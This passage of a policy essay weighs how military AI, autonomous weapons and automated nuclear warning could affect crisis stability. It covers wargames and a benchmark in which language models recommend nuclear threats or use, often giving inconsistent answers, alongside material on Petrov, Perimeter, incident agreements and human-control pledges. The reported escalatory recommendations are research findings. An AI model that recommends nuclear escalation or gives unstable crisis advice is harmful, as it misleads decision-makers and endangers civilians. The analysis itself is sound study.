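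League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put the rate of tactical nuclear use in Payne's games at 95 percent and suggest that the design of the game may be responsible. They simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries in which the models set their own goals and described their moves freely. The models found ways out of the dispute, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they cannot say whether the goal or the freedom to invent moves made the difference, and they propose a larger experiment to find out.

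*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, tested single decisions instead of a whole game. It varied the countries and wording in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and almost all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9 percent of its answers, and it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

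Repetition may explain some of the gap between this and Payne's 95 percent. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with an independent 20 percent chance of choosing a drastic step on each turn would have a 97 percent chance of choosing one at least once in 16 turns. The two studies measure different things, and turns in a crisis are not independent, but a modest chance at each decision can still add up to a very high chance over a whole crisis.

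The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when given extra sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. A model whose recommendation changes when the question is repeated should not make the final decision, though these results do not prove that the models are unusually prone to recommend escalation.

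All these experiments are weak evidence about autonomous weapons. A drone that searches for landing craft compares pictures with patterns and follows preset limits. It does not weigh its country's reputation or decide whether to bluff. Its most likely errors are mistaking a ferry for a warship or a reflection for a launch, and a game about heads of state cannot measure either. The models also had unlimited time for each turn, so we can learn little about speed from the games. The games are more relevant to decision-support systems, because a staff officer may ask a model for options in a real crisis. A better test of autonomous weapons would run the control programs of two opposing forces against each other thousands of times, with false alarms added. Each country could at least run this test with its own software and its best guess at the enemy's.

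### How machines might give leaders more room

There is a good case that autonomous forces could make crises safer. A destroyer's captain may have to fire at a doubtful target to save the 300 people aboard, whereas an uncrewed boat can wait, because the navy would lose only a machine if the target turned out to be hostile. Altmann and Sauer, who want autonomous weapons banned, note that supporters of the weapons make this argument, claiming that a machine could hold its fire for longer because it has no instinct for self-preservation. In the threshold model, putting fewer lives at risk reduces the loss from being struck first, so there is more reason to wait.

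Leaders also tolerate the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crew, though they may then risk more clashes. Better sensors may remove false fears. If a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance of attack, and its drones then find the opponent's landing ships empty and in port, its estimate may fall well below any reasonable threshold for acting. Horowitz adds that tired or frightened people make mistakes too, and that software which recognises a threat sooner could give them more time to think.

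Each of these benefits depends on how the force uses its machines. An uncrewed boat can hold its fire only if its commander programs it to, and the commander may care more about losing the boat's missiles than its hull. A drone that finds empty landing ships might also find airfields crowded with unprotected aircraft, which would make striking first more attractive. The argument that uncrewed machines encourage restraint is strongest for scouts that report what they see and weakest for armed swarms with permission to fire back.

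### An agreement on incidents

Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The older agreement set rules for warships operating near each other and gave the two navies a regular way to discuss dangerous encounters, but it did not limit the number of ships. Horowitz thinks it only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. A new version could encourage countries to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, and perhaps to warn each other when one malfunctions. The existing American and Chinese talks on maritime incidents would be a natural place to start.

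Such a warning might be hard to believe. If an American drone boat rammed a Chinese patrol ship, Washington might truthfully blame a software fault, but Beijing would have no easy way to check. Payne built the same problem into the crisis games by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one and telling only that model about the change. A record of earlier, honest reports could make a warning more credible in a real crisis, so the agreement would work best if the two countries began using it in quiet times, over small accidents.

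The United States could also adopt some rules alone. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game by the Washington think tank CNAS and the Hoover Institution, in which experts considered how uncrewed craft could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. They concluded that American and allied forces should follow new safety rules even if China rejected or broke them. That makes sense for rules about keeping a safe distance and behaving predictably, which prevent accidents with little military disadvantage. It is less convincing for rules about when to fire, because an opponent might exploit a delay it knew about.

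### Building in a pause

The nearest equivalent to the stock exchange's five-second pause would be a pause in the weapon's rules. A drone that came under fire could retreat and ask for orders. A swarm could be allowed to destroy incoming missiles but need a person's approval to attack the ship that launched them. These rules would limit the machines' fast actions to defense and leave people to decide whether to widen the fighting.

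The risk of pausing for human approval depends on the weapon. A minute's pause hardly matters before launching a slow anti-ship missile that will fly for half an hour. Two swarms a kilometre apart have only 20 seconds to act, so a side that paused for a minute could lose its swarm. If the swarm's communications link had also failed, nobody could approve the attack. Armed forces would probably accept pauses more readily for long-range attacks than for close combat. This is fortunate, because an attack on a distant base or ship is also more likely to widen a war.

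Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the major powers to keep their autonomous forces apart, or to bar those forces from attacking nuclear weapons. They doubt that countries able to build such forces would accept the loss of capability, and prefer a full ban. But a full ban would take away much more capability, so their objection applies to it even more strongly.

### American and Chinese proposals, and the problem of checking

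Experts in both countries are still looking for common ground. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), written by an American and a Chinese author, proposes steps the two governments could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Such proposals bind neither government, but they can help officials find out which terms both sides understand in the same way. The two governments may understand "human control" differently, since China objects only to a very narrow class of weapons and American policy does not require a person to approve each shot.

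Even if both sides agreed on a definition, neither could easily check that the other was keeping its word. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference could be a single checkbox on a screen. No armed force would show a rival the software that runs its weapons, and one that did could change the setting back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

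Altmann and Sauer suggest "glass boxes" that would securely record the data passing between a weapon and its operator. After a suspected violation, a country would hand the encrypted records to an international body. This could help settle a dispute over one drone strike, and knowing a record existed might discourage cheating. But the investigation would come after the attack, which might be too late in a crisis between China and the United States. Governments would also fear the records could reveal how their weapons worked.

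Schelling found much the same difficulty with alarms. Both sides would be better off if both made their alarms less sensitive, but each would be tempted to cheat, and neither could see the other's settings. The settings depend on how long a commander will wait to be sure, which no inspector can measure in advance. Schelling proposed changes that the other side could see, either making one's own forces visibly less capable of surprise attack or improving warning on both sides. The richer country might even gain by paying for a better alarm for its opponent.

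Keeping autonomous weapons a minimum distance apart may be the most useful limit that each side can see the other obeying. Countries can use radar and satellites to check where a drone carrier is, even if they cannot find out who would order its drones to attack. If two countries kept their swarms at least 50 kilometres apart, a drone flying at 50 metres a second would need almost 17 minutes to cross the gap, long enough for an officer to look at the evidence and telephone the other side. A missile at five times the speed of sound would cross it in about 30 seconds, so its launchers would have to stay much farther away, and there is little room for that in the Taiwan Strait.

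## Nuclear forces: warning time and the ability to retaliate

A government that expects an attack to destroy most of its nuclear weapons within the first half hour has little time to check a doubtful warning, unlike a government with secure submarines. A fast conventional war could make a government fear such a loss even if neither side wanted a nuclear war.

### How conventional fighting could reach nuclear forces

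Many military systems are used for both conventional and nuclear war. American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of missile, and some communications satellites carry orders to both kinds of forces. China's DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If American forces destroyed DF-26 launchers to protect Guam, they would also destroy part of China's nuclear force, and Chinese officers could not easily tell whether that was the aim. If China followed its own theory of war and attacked American sensors, command posts and communications, it could likewise damage the systems that warn the United States of a nuclear attack.

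Johnson writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* that Chinese analysts regard any cyber intrusion into China's nuclear command networks as highly escalatory, even if the intruder only wants to spy. The access that lets a spy copy files might also let an attacker block a launch order.

Attacks on sites linked to nuclear forces have already happened without leading to nuclear war. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar at Armavir that watches for nuclear missiles. India struck sites linked to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their short conflict in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). These cases are only mildly reassuring. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia did not have to wonder whether a nuclear strike would follow, as it would have if American missiles had hit the radar. Targeting software such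 as Maven could also put a radar or bunker on a long target list before anyone noticed its nuclear role.

### How much time a warning leaves

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile from a submarine near the coast might take 12. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that satellites need 3 minutes to detect and report a launch, officers need 5 to interpret the report, and sending an order and launching in return takes 7, and that better software cuts the interpretation to 1 minute.

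| Attack | Flight time | Interpreting the warning | Left for leaders to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | 30 min | 5 min | 15 min |
| Intercontinental missile | 30 min | 1 min | 19 min |
| Submarine missile | 12 min | 5 min | None |
| Submarine missile | 12 min | 1 min | 1 min |

Software saves four minutes whether the missile is intercontinental or launched from a submarine. Leaders facing an intercontinental missile could use that time to telephone the other capital or wait for data from a second sensor, but a submarine missile leaves them almost no time to think, even with perfect software.

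A government faces a deadline only if it wants to launch its missiles before the enemy's land, a policy called launch on warning. If its submarines would survive the attack, it can decide afterward. Making weapons harder to destroy can therefore give leaders hours to decide, compared with the minutes gained from faster analysis.

A few extra minutes of warning would still be useful. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that today's warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. Horowitz adds that recognizing a launch sooner could let leaders think more carefully. But there are too few real nuclear attacks to train a program on, so developers would have to use simulated ones. A program trained this way might do well in every test but fail on an unfamiliar real signal.

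### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system, Oko, signalled an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. The false alarm is usually attributed to sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellites registered as the flames of missiles.

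Petrov later said that a real American attack was very unlikely to begin with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new warning system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The crews of USS Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries either lacked such independent reasons for doubt or failed to use them.

It is uncertain how close the world came to nuclear war. Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for radar confirmation, or doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles. But relations were very tense that autumn, and they would have had only minutes to decide.

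Oko did not use machine learning, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an AI warning system would fail. It shows that an automated warning can be badly wrong and that a person can catch the error, but one success is not enough to judge how reliably other officers would do so. As in the Minab strike, requiring human approval would not by itself have guaranteed a good result.

Petrov's reasoning might also be less reliable today. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as wanting "rationally employable, limited options" for nuclear use. An officer who expects a limited strike has less reason to dismiss a warning of five missiles.

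VRYAN, another Soviet system of the period, is a closer parallel to modern decision support. Johnson describes it as a computer program meant to warn Soviet leaders if the United States was preparing a first strike. Its data were often biased, and its results increased the Kremlin's fear of an American attack even without a sensor failure.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", to retaliate even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, the system would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order.

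Much about Perimeter is disputed, including how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In a common account, leaders had to switch it on during a crisis, and a small crew in a deep bunker made the final decision. Former Soviet officials and weapons designers have disagreed about whether anyone built a version that needed no crew. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed, but the public does not know what it can do now.

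The version of Perimeter with a crew gave subordinates launch authority in advance, but they could still refuse to use it. In the version without a crew, a false detection combined with a communications failure could have started a nuclear war. The United States automated less. A person had to start its Emergency Action Message system, which then automatically delivered the launch order to commanders in the field.

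Perimeter did not use machine learning either. It is good evidence that a nuclear power afraid of losing its leaders will consider automating part of the decision to retaliate, but not that it would trust a machine-learning system with that decision. Perimeter may also have made crises safer in one way, because a Soviet leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if the leadership were killed had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

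### A disarming strike on 100 launchers

A disarming strike is an attempt to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance, *p*, of destroying each. On average, 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive. The chance of destroying all 100 is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers surviving on average | Chance of destroying all 100 |
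|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker that destroys 95 of 100 nuclear launchers has done very well by the standards of conventional war, but the five survivors could still destroy several cities. Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 99 percent makes destroying all 100 about 60 times as likely, if the outcomes are independent.

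Missile defence can have the same effect. Suppose each launcher holds one missile with one warhead, the strike destroys 95 percent of the launchers, and the attacker's defences stop 80 percent of the surviving missiles. Each launcher then has a 1 percent chance of getting a warhead through, and the chance that none does is again 37 percent. This is one reason Russia and China object to Golden Dome, the large American missile-defence project that President Trump announced in January 2025.

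The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the result against one launcher doesn't affect the chances against the others. This is unlikely to be true if the same software tracks them all. Suppose the software works perfectly four times in five, and the strike destroys all 100 launchers. One time in five, decoys fool the software and 25 launchers survive. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance of destroying all 100 is now 80 percent instead of 0.6 percent, and the attacker also has a 20 percent chance of facing 25 survivors.

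Fear of such a strike may grow well before anyone can carry it out, because the two sides weigh the same odds differently. If each launcher has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, the 63 percent chance that at least one survives gives a cautious attacker a very strong reason not to attack, but the defender still faces a 37 percent chance of losing them all. The defender also cannot observe the attacker's real percentage. It sees new drones, satellites and boastful announcements, and has to plan years ahead for the capabilities they might lead to.

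A defender that fears losing its ability to retaliate may scatter its launchers, switch to launch on warning or let local commanders fire. Losing that ability would also make being struck first worse, so a weaker suspicion that the other side is about to attack would be enough to make attacking first look worthwhile.

### Could AI find the launchers and submarines?

AI could help an attacker combine pictures from many drones and satellites quickly enough to follow mobile launchers almost continuously. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. Software could also suggest where to search next. A US Navy research programme, Task Force Ocean, tried to train programs that could track submarines better than people can.

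Horowitz gives good reasons to doubt that this would be enough. The attacker would have to track every launcher at once across a large country, send the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away when a missile with a 30-minute flight arrived. The defender would also use decoys, tunnels and jamming.

Submarines are harder still to find. Radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so a small underwater drone that finds a submarine cannot easily report it. The drone also has little room for batteries and must stay quiet. Watching even the known passages would take a very large number of sensors. Better software alone will not remove these physical and engineering limits, though AI could speed up the design of better batteries and sensors.

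The defender can use AI too. Software could plan unpredictable routes for launchers, generate convincing decoys or find intruders in a command network. An uncrewed submarine might stay at sea for months or years, which could make retaliation more certain for a country with few submarines. But it would have nobody aboard to question a strange order or deal with an accident.

### Horowitz's argument

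Horowitz argues that a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate will shape how it uses AI. A country that fears a disarming strike may accept a faster but less reliable warning system because it sees being too slow as the greater risk, while a country confident that it could retaliate has little to gain from such a system. The same reasoning explains why the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automated system for launching a retaliatory nuclear strike.

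The cycle of overtrust, undertrust and experience that Horowitz expects in conventional forces could also affect nuclear warning. As evidence of overtrust, Horowitz cites experiments in which people monitored a system either alone or with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it had not flagged and following its wrong advice even when other instruments showed the right answer. A future officer in Petrov's position might be less willing to overrule an AI system whose reports had been correct for years.

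Trusting a nuclear warning program too little could be dangerous if officers ignored it when it correctly identified a false alarm. Union generals in the American Civil War also trusted new technology too little when they preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones. Horowitz thinks that trusting missile warning programs slightly too little could still be useful, as a guard against trusting them too much.

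Armed forces may not pass through these stages in order. A warning program may run for 20 years without seeing a real attack, so its users get little of the experience that is supposed to correct their trust. Upgrades could also restart the process. Horowitz acknowledges that hardly any evidence exists yet on AI in nuclear systems, so the argument is a prediction.

### The United States, Russia and China

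The United States fits the prediction best. It has 14 ballistic-missile submarines, and those at sea are very hard to find, so it can expect to retaliate even if it loses its bombers and all 400 of its land-based missiles. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for automating nuclear decisions. In 2016 the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces wanted the new B-21 bomber to have a crew, because he liked having "the man in the loop" for nuclear missions. But the United States also keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning of an attack, so its leaders could face a deadline even though their submarines make one unnecessary.

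Russia has about a dozen ballistic-missile submarines and many mobile launchers, so a disarming strike against it would be extremely risky. Yet it has shown more interest than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons. In October 2025, Vladimir Putin announced a successful test of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz treats the state of the project as uncertain and attributes Russia's interest to its conventional weakness against the United States, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the number of warheads that would survive a first strike isn't enough to predict what a country will automate. Russia's fear of American missile defences may matter as much.

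New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Each side can still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but the treaty's limits and inspection provisions no longer apply, so worst-case estimates are harder to disprove.

China's position is changing fastest. American officials estimated that it had about 600 warheads in 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. It has built around 320 new missile silos, and in July 2026 it carried out its third missile test in the Pacific. Its six ballistic-missile submarines must pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, so they give China less confidence in its ability to retaliate than American submarines give the United States.

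By Horowitz's reasoning, China's nuclear build-up should make it less tempted by risky automation. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, going from 100 launchers to 300 would cut the chance of losing all of them from 37 percent to 5 percent. But American officials think China is moving towards launch on warning, which would put its leaders under time pressure that a larger force could have spared them. Johnson writes that Beijing worries more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm. If so, it may make its warning systems more sensitive.

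Horowitz also expects autocratic governments such as Russia's and China's to accept riskier automation because they distrust their soldiers. But as with China's conventional forces, leaders may distrust software just as much. Neither government is known to have given a program authority to launch nuclear weapons.

### Johnson's more pessimistic view

Johnson agrees with Horowitz that insecure countries will be most inclined to automate retaliation, and names China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia. They disagree about whether armed forces will remain cautious. Horowitz points out that armed forces want weapons that work, test them strictly and dislike losing control of them. Johnson expects competition to override this caution, as governments cut corners on safety to gain an advantage or because they fear an opponent already has.

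Johnson argues persuasively that people's mistakes seldom repeat in the same way, but the same program installed at ten warning centres could make the same mistake at all ten. A government might then take ten matching alarms for strong confirmation when they all came from one error. Separate programs using different sensors would reduce this danger, as the ground radars did in 1983.

Johnson also doubts that better intelligence would calm a crisis unless both sides had equal access to it and trusted it. That condition seems too strict, since one side's own satellites or drones could be enough to dispel its false fear of an attack.

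Some of Johnson's technical evidence is out of date, such as a program that mistook a baby's toothbrush for a baseball bat. Today's models are far better at recognising pictures, but a better model for nuclear warning would still lack examples of real attacks. Johnson convincingly lists ways automation could go wrong, but Horowitz better explains why governments have so far been careful.

### Pledges to keep people in control

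The United States, Britain and France promised in August 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these and later statements.

| Country | Statement | What it covers |
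|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Joint paper, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions |
| United States | Report of May 2026 | A person "in the loop" for both informing and executing the president's decisions |
| China | Joint statement with Biden, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| China | White paper, 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" to be under human control |
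| Russia | Report to the 2026 nuclear treaty conference | Human judgment to play "a decisive role" |
| India | Statement, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Support for the principle; urges all nuclear powers to endorse it |

The list contains no pledge from North Korea or Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Perry World House notes that governments have not yet formally committed to renouncing AI that decides on a launch by itself. The existing statements are political promises that no inspector checks.

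The American, British and French promise covers the information that reaches a leader, while the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision. Under the latter, a president could keep full control of the decision but rely on a warning that nobody had examined. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that governments still lack shared definitions of terms such as "human control". Even the crewed version of Perimeter would arguably satisfy most of these pledges, since a person would give the final order.

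The pledges also do not restrict conventional attacks on nuclear forces. An autonomous drone that destroyed a radar used to warn of nuclear attack would not break any of them, even though the opponent might respond with nuclear weapons.

In late 2026, the United States and China broadened the promise without making it much clearer. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Major military operations presumably include nuclear attacks, though Bessent did not name them. He also mentioned other safeguards, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions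 should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

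The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to go further by making a formal commitment on human control and holding technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear use. It also wants them to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Giving up those plans would reduce time pressure the most, and a country could do it alone, without inspecting anyone's software. But it would be hardest for the countries that are least sure their weapons would survive an attack, and Horowitz expects those countries to be the least willing to accept limits on automatic retaliation.
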